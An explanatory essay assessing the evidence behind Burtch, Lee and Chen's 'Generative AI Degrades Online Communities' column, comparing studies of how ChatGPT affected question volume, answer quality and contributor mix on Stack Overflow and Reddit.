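# "Generative AI Degrades Online Communities": the public case made by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen

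## The column and the study behind it

*Generative AI Degrades Online Communities*, by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, is a three-page column in the March 2024 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. It argues that ChatGPT is drawing people away from online knowledge communities, where volunteers ask and answer questions for one another, and that the remaining answers are getting worse. All three authors are at Boston University's Questrom School of Business. Burtch's research includes why individuals take part in online social settings, and Lee's includes how AI affects firms and consumers, according to their university profiles. Chen, a doctoral candidate, studies how patients take up generative AI, according to Chen's research page.

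Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow, the largest knowledge community for programmers, in 2008. A user posts a question under one or more topic tags, such as "python" or "sql", other users answer it, and readers vote the answers up or down. Questions must concern a specific programming problem, and users close those that are broad or invite opinion. Reddit is a far more general site, divided into topic forums called subreddits, many of them for software developers. People ask technical questions there, but they also chat and trade opinions about tools.

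OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. In the first sample conversation in the announcement (OpenAI, 2022), a user pasted in code that wasn't working as expected and asked how to fix it. Programmers had been asking such questions on Stack Overflow for fourteen years. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

### The argument

In the column, Burtch, Lee and Chen argue that participation in online communities is falling because people who would once have asked a community now ask a chatbot. They estimate that by late March 2023 ChatGPT had cut daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12%, and that weekly questions on its 50 most popular topics had dropped by more than 10% per topic. They add that the fall in participation has made the answers worse, judging by readers' votes. Worse answers would give people another reason to leave, which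 is why they warn of a "vicious cycle".

On Reddit forums about the same technologies, however, the authors found "virtually no evidence of any declines in participation". They attribute this to what they call social fabric, the bonds among members that give people a reason to take part beyond getting information, and conclude that communities without it suffer most.

The column describes only briefly how the cycle would work. An earlier conference version, Burtch, Lee and Chen's *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement* ("UGC" is user-generated content), gives more detail. People who answer strangers' questions for free often want recognition, or a reputation that might help their careers, and both require an audience. When the askers leave, answering brings less of either. Meanwhile, chatbots make answers easier to produce, probably most of all for people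 who know little about the subject and are poorly equipped to catch a chatbot's mistakes. So experts gradually leave while weak answers multiply, and people who want reliable answers depend more on AI tools owned by private firms.

Burtch, Lee and Chen also raise the opposite possibility, that a competent volunteer with a chatbot could answer more questions, faster, including some that would previously have taken too long. Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger, so the case depends on the data.

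### Three versions

The conference version dates from June 2023 and covers Stack Overflow alone. Its evidence on visits is a chart of monthly traffic, and it mentions Reddit only when discussing theory. The column, which summarised the full paper, followed in March 2024 and added an estimate for visits and the Reddit comparison. The journal *Scientific Reports* published the full paper, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024), on 6 May 2024.

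The estimated fall in questions was 18% in the conference version, "more than 10%" in the column, and about 15% in the slides for a June 2024 talk, *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*. The slides give the same estimate for the fall in visits.

### Counting visits

Estimating how many visits Stack Overflow lost because of ChatGPT requires knowing how much traffic the site would have had in early 2023 if OpenAI had not released it. Nobody can observe that traffic, so researchers estimate it and call the estimate a counterfactual. Burtch and colleagues built theirs as a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other series chosen to closely track Stack Overflow's traffic before the release.

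Their raw material was daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites, from September 2022 to March 2023, as estimated by the web-analytics firm SimilarWeb. They chose the weights with LASSO, a regression technique that penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to zero, which leaves only the sites that help the prediction. They fitted the weights on the days before 30 November and then held them fixed. For each later day, the predicted traffic to Stack Overflow is the weighted sum of that day's real traffic at the chosen sites:

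predicted visits on day *t* = *w*₁ × (visits to site 1 on day *t*) + *w*₂ × (visits to site 2 on day *t*) + …

The estimated effect is the actual count minus this prediction. Traffic to the other sites also dips at Christmas and recovers in January, so the prediction can include those changes. The estimate was roughly 1 million fewer people a day than predicted, or about 12% of the site's traffic just before the release.

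The prediction closely matched the real series up to ChatGPT's release, and Burtch, Lee and Chen take that as support for it. It is some support, but a good fit is fairly easy to get with only about 90 days to match and a thousand candidate series to match them with, even though LASSO is designed partly to limit overfitting. The method also assumes that ChatGPT left the chosen sites more or less unaffected. If they also lost visitors to it, the true loss at Stack Overflow was larger than 12%.

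### Counting questions

Most people who visit a site like Stack Overflow read an old answer and leave, so fewer visits don't necessarily mean fewer new questions. The authors counted the questions under each of the 50 most popular tags using the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's records.

The difficulty was finding something to compare them with. ChatGPT became available to users of every topic on the same day, which left no untouched group of topics. The authors used the previous year in its place. They took one window from 1 October 2022 to 19 March 2023 and another covering the same dates a year earlier, cut both at 30 November, and applied difference-in-differences: the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group. With the coefficients written out, the regression in the conference version is

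questions(*i*, *t*) = topic(*i*) + *a* × Treat + *b* × Post + *c* × (Treat × Post) + error

where *i* is a topic and *t* a week. Treat equals 1 in the later window and 0 in the earlier one. Post equals 1 after 30 November in either window. Each topic has its own constant, topic(*i*), so that a huge topic and a modest one can sit in the same regression. The coefficient *a* picks up the general difference between the two years and *b* the usual change from autumn to winter. What remains is *c*, the extra change in the winter of 2022–23, and this is the number the authors attribute to ChatGPT.

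An example makes it easier to see. These weekly question counts for a single topic are invented:

| Window | October–November | December–mid-March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 1,000 | 950 | −50 |
| 2022–23 | 900 | 740 | −160 |

The topic was already receiving 100 fewer questions a week in the autumn of 2022 than a year earlier. That gap doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares changes, not levels. If the topic had lost 50 questions a week over the winter, as it did the year before, it would have fallen from 900 to 850. Instead it fell to 740. The difference-in-differences estimate is −160 − (−50) = −110 questions a week, about 13% of the expected 850.

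In the real data, Burtch and colleagues found that questions fell 18% over the four months after the release, and that the decline began quickly. They reported roughly 20 fewer questions per topic per week, but "per week" is probably a mistake for "per day". If 20 questions were 18% of the total, the average topic among the site's 50 largest would have received only about 110 questions a week, at a time when the whole site received around 25,000. The later slides show a drop of about 150 questions per topic per week, or roughly 20 a day.

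For the journal paper, Burtch, Lee and Chen repeated the estimate with a different technique, matrix completion, which uses patterns across topics and weeks to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. They got the same result. The fall varied considerably between topics and was larger for general-purpose languages such as Python than for tools used in companies' internal systems.

### A trend that changes pace

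Comparing a year with the year before removes the effects of anything that falls at the same time each year, such as holidays and university terms. It also removes a steady decline. If a topic loses five questions every week in both years, the loss appears in both rows of the table and cancels.

The calculation doesn't cancel out a decline that speeds up. Suppose the invented topic was losing users faster in its second year for reasons unconnected with AI, and would have dropped by 90 questions that winter instead of 50. ChatGPT's real effect would then be 70, but the calculation would still give 110, overstating the effect by 40. In the conference version, Burtch and colleagues say that activity must be "subject merely to a level-shift from one year to the next".

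Stack Overflow's history gives some reason for this worry. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that weekly posts, counting questions and answers together, had been falling since 2016, from about 110,000 to about 60,000 by 2022. The average drop was some 7,000 a year, but the pace may have varied. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that questions began falling faster in June 2020. *Coding help on StackOverflow dives as AI assistants rise*, in the trade publication DevClass, describes question numbers as fairly stable until 2020 and dropping sharply from 2022, with the decline under way before ChatGPT arrived. The three accounts differ on the shape of the decline, but all place its start before ChatGPT's release, and the two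 that discuss its speed describe a change in pace.

Burtch, Lee and Chen answer this objection with week-by-week estimates of the gap between the two years. Taking the last week before the release as the baseline, they found no significant differences in the earlier weeks. If the decline had been accelerating strongly in October and November 2022, a difference should have appeared in those weeks.

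That helps partly. October and November cover less than nine weeks, and a slow acceleration could be too faint to detect in that time but still add up over the next sixteen. The timing of the drop supports the authors better. It began soon after the release, and there is no particular reason why a site's gradual loss of appeal would cause a drop that week.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the previous year. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, over the same calendar weeks, with four sites where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where OpenAI did not officially offer the service. The other two were mathematics forums, since the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at advanced mathematics. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months after the release, and by about 25% at the end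 of that period. Weekly posts went from around 60,000 to 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the old average rate of decline. An acceleration could have inflated the Boston estimate somewhat, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

### Reddit, and who stopped asking

For Reddit, Burtch and colleagues took daily post counts from the tracking site subredditstats.com, matched Stack Overflow topics with subreddits on the same technology, and ran the same prior-year comparison. They detected no decline, either on average or in individual subreddits. The matching was incomplete because three relevant subreddits, for JavaScript, jQuery and Django, had no data, and some topics had no obvious subreddit. They attribute the result to Reddit's more sociable character, an interpretation that this comparison does not test directly.

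The Reddit result also counts against the explanation that programmers in general needed less help that winter. If they had, perhaps because companies were starting fewer projects, Reddit's developer forums would probably have gone quieter too. The comparison could still miss a cause that affected only Stack Overflow.

The authors then asked who had stopped posting. For every question, they measured the asker's account tenure, the number of days since that user opened the account, and applied the same year-on-year design. Average tenure began to rise soon after ChatGPT's release. Words of six or more characters also became more frequent in the questions, which the authors treat as a sign of greater complexity. They take the two findings to mean that newer users with simpler problems went to the chatbot, while the people still asking were more established and had harder questions.

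The idea that mainly beginners left is plausible, but it rests on rough measures. A veteran programmer can open an account today, and a beginner's question may well be full of words like "string", "function" and "variable". Burtch, Lee and Chen acknowledge the problem with word length. The idea also conflicts with a result from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who sorted users by how many times they had posted before, from newcomers to people with more than 100 posts, and found similar declines among the more and the less experienced. Both findings could be right, because the age of an account and the number of posts made from it are different things. Still, the evidence that mainly beginners left is weaker than the evidence that the number of questions fell.

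### What the authors concede

Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that their causal reading depends on nothing else having affected Stack Overflow at the same time, such as a large rival community appearing that winter. Difference-in-differences can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that was new after 30 November 2022, including Stack Overflow's own ban on ChatGPT-written answers, announced on 5 December. But the ban was a reaction to ChatGPT, so its effect arguably counts as part of ChatGPT's.

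They also grant that the results may be specific to software, where chatbots had a lot of public material to learn from, and that they cannot tell whether the same thing is happening inside workplaces. In the column they go further, although the measured declines all come from one website. They suggest that a similar dynamic could play out in any online knowledge community, including the private ones that companies run for their staff, and they close by describing large negative effects on such communities in general.

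Finally, Burtch, Lee and Chen concede that the longer run might look different, because their data stop in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow later fared much worse. New questions fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 969 in September 2026, according to the site's public records as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

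## Whether communities shrank, worsened or both

"Degrades" in the column's title covers three claims that need separate evidence: fewer people take part, the answers get worse, and each decline worsens the other. A community can lose half its questions and still answer the rest just as well. It can also lose people and quality at the same time for a shared reason, without either loss causing the other.

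### Visits and posts

Participation on Stack Overflow clearly fell after ChatGPT's release, but the size of the fall depends on the comparison. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got their average fall of 15%, relative to four sites where ChatGPT was less useful, from this regression:

log posts(*p*, *t*) = site(*p*) + week(*t*) + *β* × Treated(*p*, *t*) + error

Here *p* is a site and *t* a week. The constant for each week accounts for anything that affects all five sites at once, such as Christmas. Treated equals 1 only for Stack Overflow after the release. Posts enter as logarithms, so the *β* estimate of −0.163 means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%. The later figure of 25% comes from a version with a separate *β* for each week, in which the gap widens gradually and levels off by the end of April 2023. The researchers regard it as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away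 from the comparison sites too.

These figures count questions and answers together. For questions alone, the average fall is 10%, and a 95% confidence interval would just include zero. The Boston estimates, which count only questions, are larger.

In August 2023 Stack Overflow said its traffic that year had averaged about 5% below 2022. It was responding to some people who had read a widely shared graph as showing a drop of 35% or even 50%. The company reported a larger dip of about 14% in April, which it thought probably came from developers trying out new AI tools.

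The 5% fall doesn't contradict the 12% that Burtch, Lee and Chen estimated. The company compared traffic with the previous year's, whereas they compared it with what they would have expected without ChatGPT. If visits would otherwise have grown by 8%, losing 12% of them to ChatGPT would leave traffic 5% lower than the year before (1.08 × 0.88 ≈ 0.95). On a site that is already shrinking, the total fall is larger than ChatGPT's effect. Weekly posts fell by a third in the six months after the release, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put ChatGPT's effect at 25%, presumably because posting on the comparison sites fell too. The two traffic figures also cover different months and were measured differently, so they need not match.

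### Twelve years of question counts

The Pragmatic Engineer dates the start of the decline in questions to around 2014, and the busiest month was indeed March 2014, with about 207,000. The yearly totals turn later. They stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which takes its figures from the site's public records:

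| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

The site had a long plateau, then a slow decline with a bump in the first year of the pandemic, and then a collapse.

Published question counts for July 2026 disagree. PPC Land gave 1,442 in early August, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) gave 1,304 about a week later, and KIberblick found 1,175 in data from late October. This is probably because the public database leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total shrinks as moderators and users remove posts. Older months have had longer to shrink, so the true fall from the 2014 peak is probably even steeper than the recorded 99%. Deletion can't explain the June 2026 figures, though, because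 KIberblick's count of 1,705 is higher than the 1,076 PPC Land gave months earlier. The monthly figures are reliable enough to show the overall trend, but not finer details such as whether the fall paused that summer.

Stack Overflow responded to claims that it was dead in a blog post on 29 October 2026, *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*. In the extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice-president of community argues that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge. In the company's latest developer survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Respondents also reported asking more advanced questions and visiting the site to check AI-generated answers. According to the post, AI developers use the site's content to train and improve their models,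 and the company now sells a knowledge product to businesses and runs an exchange for AI agents.

Much of this is fair. A count of new questions doesn't measure readers, and the archive of roughly 24 million questions is still there. But the reply defends the company and the archive, while the column was about people taking part. Whatever happens to the business, people have nearly stopped asking questions in the community, which receives about a thousand a month. The survey is also a weak guide to people who have left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the 2023 edition recruited through Stack Overflow and related sites, which favours people who still use them. That edition had 89,184 responses. The 2026 edition had just over 30,000, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

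### How much of the fall is due to AI

Good comparison sites exist only for the first six months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided against extending their estimates beyond May 2023 because language models were becoming available in Russia and China and getting better at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer showed what happens without the models. For the later collapse, the yearly totals allow only a cruder estimate, made by projecting the site's earlier decline forward and measuring how far the site has fallen below that trend.

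Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, there would have been around 820,000 in 2025, and the actual number was 87% lower. At the average rate of decline since 2016, about 8% a year, there would have been around 1,050,000, and the actual number was 90% lower. On these assumptions, AI accounts for between 58% and 76% of the questions lost between 2022 and 2025, and between a third and just under half of those lost since the 2016 peak.

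These shares are rough, and they attribute to AI anything else that went wrong after 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to video tutorials and to programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, which developers began joining around 2020 and where asking questions was much more relaxed. Many users blame Stack Overflow's strict moderation. But both causes predate ChatGPT, so the projected decline already includes much of their effect. PPC Land makes a similar point, noting that people had complained about moderation for years, yet the site still took more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. Moderation would therefore have needed some new trigger to cause a collapse.

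Evidence on individuals also links ChatGPT to lower participation, but it is much weaker. Using the 2023 survey, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared ChatGPT users with non-users of the same age, experience, job situation and programming language. The ChatGPT users were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week. The way the survey recruited people probably makes this an underestimate, but early adopters may also differ from non-users in ways the comparison didn't account for.

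### Whether the answers got worse

Burtch, Lee and Chen used more down-votes than up-votes as a proxy for a low-quality answer, and found that such answers became more common after ChatGPT's release. In his slides for the June 2024 talk, Burtch describes this as a test for "second-order declines in quality", meaning declines that follow from the loss of participation.

The column states outright that quality declined. Burtch and colleagues are much more guarded in the journal paper, where they report the result only in the supplement and acknowledge as a limitation that vote scores may reflect things unrelated to the quality of the information.

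Vote scores could fall even if answers didn't get worse. After Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT-written answers, voters looking for them may have marked down answers that merely sounded like a chatbot. If the remaining questions were harder, fewer readers could judge the answers. Answers from the previous year have also had more time to collect up-votes that offset an early down-vote, unless the researcher counts votes over a fixed period.

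del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did fix the period. They took each post's net score five weeks after it appeared and sorted posts into good (above zero), neutral (zero) and bad (below zero). The shares of good, neutral and bad answers continued on their previous trends. Among questions, the share of good ones rose slightly for a while, mostly at the expense of neutral ones, and the share of bad ones stayed flat. When they compared the votes per post with those on the other sites, they again found no effect.

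Two studies of the same site disagree, even though they use similar measures. The study that found no change deserves more weight because it holds the voting period constant and its result holds up in a comparison with other sites. It doesn't show that quality was maintained in every respect, since votes are a weak measure of whether an answer is correct.

Studies of the posts themselves give a more favourable picture, at least for questions. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) covers about six million posts from mid-2021 to mid-2023, again using the earlier year as the comparison. The researchers rated difficulty with a model trained on programming problems already labelled with one of three difficulty levels. After ChatGPT's release, questions and answers grew longer and questions became harder, but the changes were modest. Question length rose by 6% of a standard deviation, which on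 a bell curve would move the average question from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Java questions became harder by 11% of a standard deviation. *Engagement or Entanglement*, a study of a leading question-and-answer community, likewise reports fewer posts but better and more complex questions, which drew more visits.

Harder questions do not show that answers improved, however. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) looked at answers directly, by checking whether askers accepted them. It sorted Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. Among people with at least ten posts, "consumers" had mostly asked questions (at least 80% of their posts) and "producers" had mostly answered them. When ChatGPT was released, the share of consumers' answers that askers accepted dropped by about 2 percentage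 points and kept falling. The producers' share rose by about the same amount, then fell slightly.

This fits part of the mechanism Burtch, Lee and Chen proposed, in which chatbots help people who know little to post weak answers. Kim and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer some 55,000 of the questions and measured how closely users' answers resembled the model's. The consumers' answers moved slightly closer to it at the release, while the producers' barely changed. But the overall quality of answers may not have dropped, because producers outnumbered consumers by nearly two to one and each wrote far more answers, so between these two groups the initial gain outweighed the loss. Acceptance also depends on the asker alone, who may not notice a mistake.

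An archive can get worse even if its answers stay the same, because software changes and an answer that worked in 2021 may fail with the current version. KIberblick points out that later visitors to Stack Overflow would often leave a comment saying so. With few new questions and few people to correct old answers, the archive goes out of date. This is probably the best argument that quality has degraded by 2026, but the column makes a different claim, and votes on new answers can't measure this kind of decline.

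### Who left

Whether decline leads to further decline depends largely on who leaves. The remaining questions go unanswered if the experts leave. If beginners with routine questions leave, the experts lose some of their audience but may also have less tedious work to do.

The studies seem to contradict one another about which users left. Burtch, Lee and Chen's data on account ages suggested that mainly newer users did, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest drop among first-time posters, whose posts fell by about 8% relative to the comparison sites. The drop was about 22% for people with 1 to 10 earlier posts and for those with 11 to 100, and about 15% for those with more than 100. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out the conflict with Burtch, Lee and Chen's result and leave it for later work to resolve.

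The results conflict partly because the two measures define "new" differently, one by account age and the other by number of posts. Someone who opened an account in 2018, read the site for years and asked a first question in 2023 is established by account age but new by number of posts. A student who joined in September 2022 and asked 15 questions by Christmas is new by account age but established by number of posts. If ChatGPT mainly drew away people like the student, both results would follow. The Boston measure also covers only people who ask questions, while the other covers everyone who posts.

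Dominik Gutt and Martin Quinn studied who moved from the Stack Exchange sites, which include Stack Overflow, to ChatGPT. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where both work, whether people moved depended on how complex their question was and how they had used forums before. A casual visitor and a regular may therefore respond differently even if they joined on the same day.

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who ask questions, and the evidence on people who answer them is less comforting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that answers fell more than questions did among experienced and expert users. They suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers were there to see it. Kim and colleagues found that producers asked about as many questions as before but wrote about 0.2 fewer answers per person at the release, against 3.8 a year earlier,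 with a further downward trend afterwards.

Kim and colleagues also report that consumers began to answer more on average. The average rose largely because it no longer included many of the people who had answered only rarely. New volunteers do not seem to have replaced those who stopped. Of the consumers who answered anything in the two years, 7,308 did so before the release and 3,413 afterwards, and only 611 of the second group were new to answering. The fall in numbers is also hard to interpret, because people chosen for being active in one year tend to be less active in the next, with or without ChatGPT.

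Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland's business school, makes the strongest claim about experts. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputation scores were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* gives Ching's explanation that people who spent years acquiring knowledge may feel nobody recognises it any more when AI can instantly produce answers that look expert.

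That is plausible, but activity records don't show why someone stopped. Infrastructure News dates the faster withdrawal to 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Established users also had other grievances. Community Data Science's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* describes conflicts between volunteers and the companies that host their communities. These conflicts began before AI and have continued as the companies sell the volunteers' work to AI developers. Stack Overflow moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on AI-generated content.

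Ching's result is compatible with the Boston one. Reputation on Stack Overflow comes mainly from other users' votes, so users with high scores have usually answered a lot of questions, and they are a small minority of those who ask them. The typical asker could therefore become more established while the best-known answerers withdrew. Ching's result is harder to reconcile with that of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in whose data the most prolific users cut back less than the middle groups. But those users still cut back substantially, and a high post count is only a rough guide to expertise.

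### Whether the decline feeds itself

The column describes a vicious cycle in which people leave, answers get worse, and the worse answers drive more people away. The evidence that answers got worse as people left is mixed, and none of these studies tests whether worse answers led more people to leave. To show that they did, researchers would have to find that participation later fell more among people who received poor answers, or in topics where answers had deteriorated, than among similar people or topics where quality held up.

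A simpler cycle could result from falling numbers alone. Fewer questions would make answering less rewarding, volunteers would leave, and asking would become less worthwhile because fewer people replied. The early data contain only faint evidence of this, because the number of questions at first fell almost as fast as volunteers left. The counts in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* work out at 1.28 answers per question in the year to May 2022 and 1.25 in the following year. Half of that second year came after ChatGPT's release, and even if the whole drop happened in that half, the ratio would still have been about 1.2.

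The later figures fit a self-reinforcing decline better, because questions fell by a larger percentage each year: 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. But steady improvement in chatbots would also produce that pattern. Over the same period, they went from answering simple coding questions to carrying out whole programming tasks. The yearly totals are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

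## Whether social ties and specialised knowledge protected participation

In their *Communications of the ACM* column, Burtch, Lee and Chen say ChatGPT hurt some communities more than others. They credit social ties among members for Reddit's stability, and specialised knowledge for the smaller losses in some Stack Overflow topics.

### The social argument

The argument about social ties has four steps:

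1. People come to online communities for company as well as for information.
2. Chatbots replace the information much better than they replace the company.
3. Reddit's developer forums are more social than Stack Overflow.
4. This difference explains why participation fell on Stack Overflow but not in those forums.

Many people come to online communities for company, but a programmer with a broken script may not. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 about why they still ask other people. Most interviewees went to AI first for a quick fact, but turned to a community when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when they needed to be sure of the answer. One checked syntax with ChatGPT but still read Stack Overflow threads about bugs. Another trusted community answers more because they came with votes, reputations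 and discussion.

Most of these are reasons to want a second opinion from someone with experience, which a stranger can give. Only a few remarks suggest attachment, such as one from an interviewee who had moved to smaller specialist groups because "they still feel human".

The survey respondents also rated how much they took part before and after generative AI appeared. The average score for asking questions fell from 3.78 to 3.18, for answering from 3.25 to 2.99, and for commenting from 3.37 to 2.48. Commenting is the most conversational of the three, so one would expect it to fall least if social ties were keeping people there, but it fell most. However, these scores rely on memory, and people may comment less because there are fewer questions to comment on.

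Burtch, Lee and Chen offer little support for the plausible claim that chatbots are poor company. In the journal paper, they cite a news article about Reddit's view that chatbots will complement human connection, and Reddit has an obvious interest in that being true. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, cite better evidence from Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who found that people rate the same supportive message as less helpful once they know an AI wrote it. Ibrahim and Zaki also describe an opposing idea, that people confide more easily in a machine because it doesn't judge them, in which case the most personal forums would lose posts first.

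Some evidence points to losses in personal forums. Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People’s Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, studied Reddit forums where people seek advice on matters such as relationships, careers and health. Across 17 of them, posts fell by 0.227 per 10,000 members per day, which Ibrahim and Zaki calculate is 8.3% of the average. According to the National University of Singapore's summary of an earlier version, which covered 20 forums, posts fell less in health and wellness forums than in the others, but comments fell more. This doesn't clearly favour either idea.

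### Two platforms with many differences

Burtch and colleagues' evidence that Reddit is more social than Stack Overflow includes *The Age of Snippet Programming*. In that study, Antelmi, Cordasco and colleagues compared two years of conversations about 20 programming languages on the two sites, ending in September 2022. Most Stack Overflow questions received a single answer, usually within two or three hours. A typical Reddit conversation had four or five comments and lasted about 16 hours.

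Longer conversations don't necessarily mean stronger social ties, since strangers can argue at length about a web framework and never interact again. Burtch, Lee and Chen had only daily post totals for Reddit, which don't show who replies to whom, so they could not measure ties.

Antelmi and colleagues also found that in those two years, before ChatGPT was released, Stack Overflow was losing users steeply while Reddit's developer forums were slowly gaining them. If Reddit's growth sped up that winter, perhaps because people were leaving Stack Overflow for it, the increase would have hidden any loss to ChatGPT.

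The comparison also counts all posts on Reddit but only questions on Stack Overflow. Suppose a subreddit gets 100 posts a week, of which 40 are questions a chatbot could answer and the rest are news, opinions and people's projects. If 15% of those questions go to ChatGPT instead, the subreddit loses six posts. Programmers had plenty to say about ChatGPT that winter, and six extra posts about it would hide the loss.

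Moderation could also explain the pattern Burtch, Lee and Chen found on its own, even if social ties had no effect. According to Huxiu, users have closed or marked down nearly half of new members' questions since Stack Overflow tightened its rules in 2014. A chatbot accepts every question, so it offered Stack Overflow's users a relief that Reddit's users needed less. Comparing only two platforms cannot separate the effects of social ties, moderation and growth.

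Comparing people on the same platform avoids most of these problems. In *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, Quinn and Gutt found that the drop in questions on Stack Exchange came mainly from casual users, who asked about 18.2% fewer. They had predicted this on the theory that casual users weigh the benefits of taking part against the drawbacks, while committed members have other reasons to stay. This finding is probably the best support for the social argument. But people can use a site heavily without being attached to the others on it, and heavy users may have kept asking because their questions were harder.

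Two studies of students suggest otherwise. Classmates have some social ties, yet *When GenAI Arrived, Forum Participation Fell* (2026) reports that participation fell in the forums of introductory computing courses. Reddit users preparing for the SAT, a US college admissions test, are mostly strangers to one another. Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, found no immediate fall in their requests for explanations, and faster growth in their questions about strategy. Neither study is strong evidence, because a course forum exists largely to answer questions about the course, and Koonchanok had no comparison group.

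### Fact-seeking on Reddit

If social ties protected Reddit, the forums where people mainly want facts should have lost posts. Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether they did.

They sorted 151 subreddits into groups before computing any results. In 26 "informational" forums, such as r/legaladvice, r/tax and r/learnpython, a good reply is a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis. Another 29 offer emotional support, and six, such as r/explainlikeimfive, satisfy idle curiosity. The remaining 90, which serve as the comparison group, are for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants, and people there mostly share projects and photos that a chatbot can't replace. Anything that affected Reddit as a whole should have affected these hobby forums too, so they provide a check that Burtch, Lee and Chen's comparison with the previous year lacked.

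Ibrahim and Zaki compared monthly posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six months a year later. Their regression, much like that of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, includes a constant for each forum and each month. Posts in informational forums rose by 0.050 on the logarithmic scale, or 5.1%, relative to hobby forums. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so it excludes a relative decline of more than 3.4%.

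They then repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, treating each one as a launch date. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so the results should have been close to zero. They averaged −0.004 for informational forums but −0.197 for curiosity forums, almost exactly the −0.202 that Ibrahim and Zaki got for curiosity forums at ChatGPT's real launch. Curiosity forums had therefore been shrinking at about the same rate, relative to the hobby forums, for at least five years, so the 18% fall measured at launch isn't clear evidence that people switched to chatbots.

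The results for the 66 dates also suggest that the 3.4% limit is a little too tight. Individual results for informational forums ranged from −0.133 to +0.093, so the method can produce an estimated fall of about 12% when nothing has happened. Their standard deviation was 0.062, but the confidence interval is based on a standard error of 0.043. Widening the interval to match would raise the limit to about 7%. This correction is rough because the periods overlap heavily, but even 7% is well below Stack Overflow's losses.

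Post totals could also hold steady if AI-written posts were replacing human ones. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki scored 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25 with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that estimates how machine-like a text is from how predictable its words are to a language model. They compared the change in the average score between informational and hobby forums, which cancels any constant bias in the detector, and did not label individual posts. To convert scores into shares of AI-written posts, they had four language models write posts to match the titles of 300 real posts, then scored the results.

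The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational forums than in hobby forums. If the difference had been 5.1 points, a decline of 8.3%, the size Gao and Hahn reported, could no longer be ruled out. With three of the four models, the upper end of the estimate exceeds 5.1 points. Ibrahim and Zaki also checked 223,775 comments for AI writing, partly with a second detector, and found that the share of AI-written comments rose no more in informational forums than in hobby forums. But neither detector could reliably recognise comments written by two of the four models.

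ChatGPT had far fewer users in early 2023 than later, so Ibrahim and Zaki also looked at 2024–25. Informational forums had 24% more posts, relative to hobby forums, than in 2021–22. They don't attribute the increase to ChatGPT, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in early 2024 and began showing AI summaries in its search results soon afterwards. But the increase does make a large delayed decline unlikely.

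Gao and Hahn's 8.3% decline and Ibrahim and Zaki's 5.1% rise come from the same site at about the same time, but the studies used different samples and methods. Gao and Hahn compared forums only with themselves a year earlier. Ibrahim and Zaki's result deserves more weight because they used a comparison group from the same months and tested how their method behaves when nothing happens.

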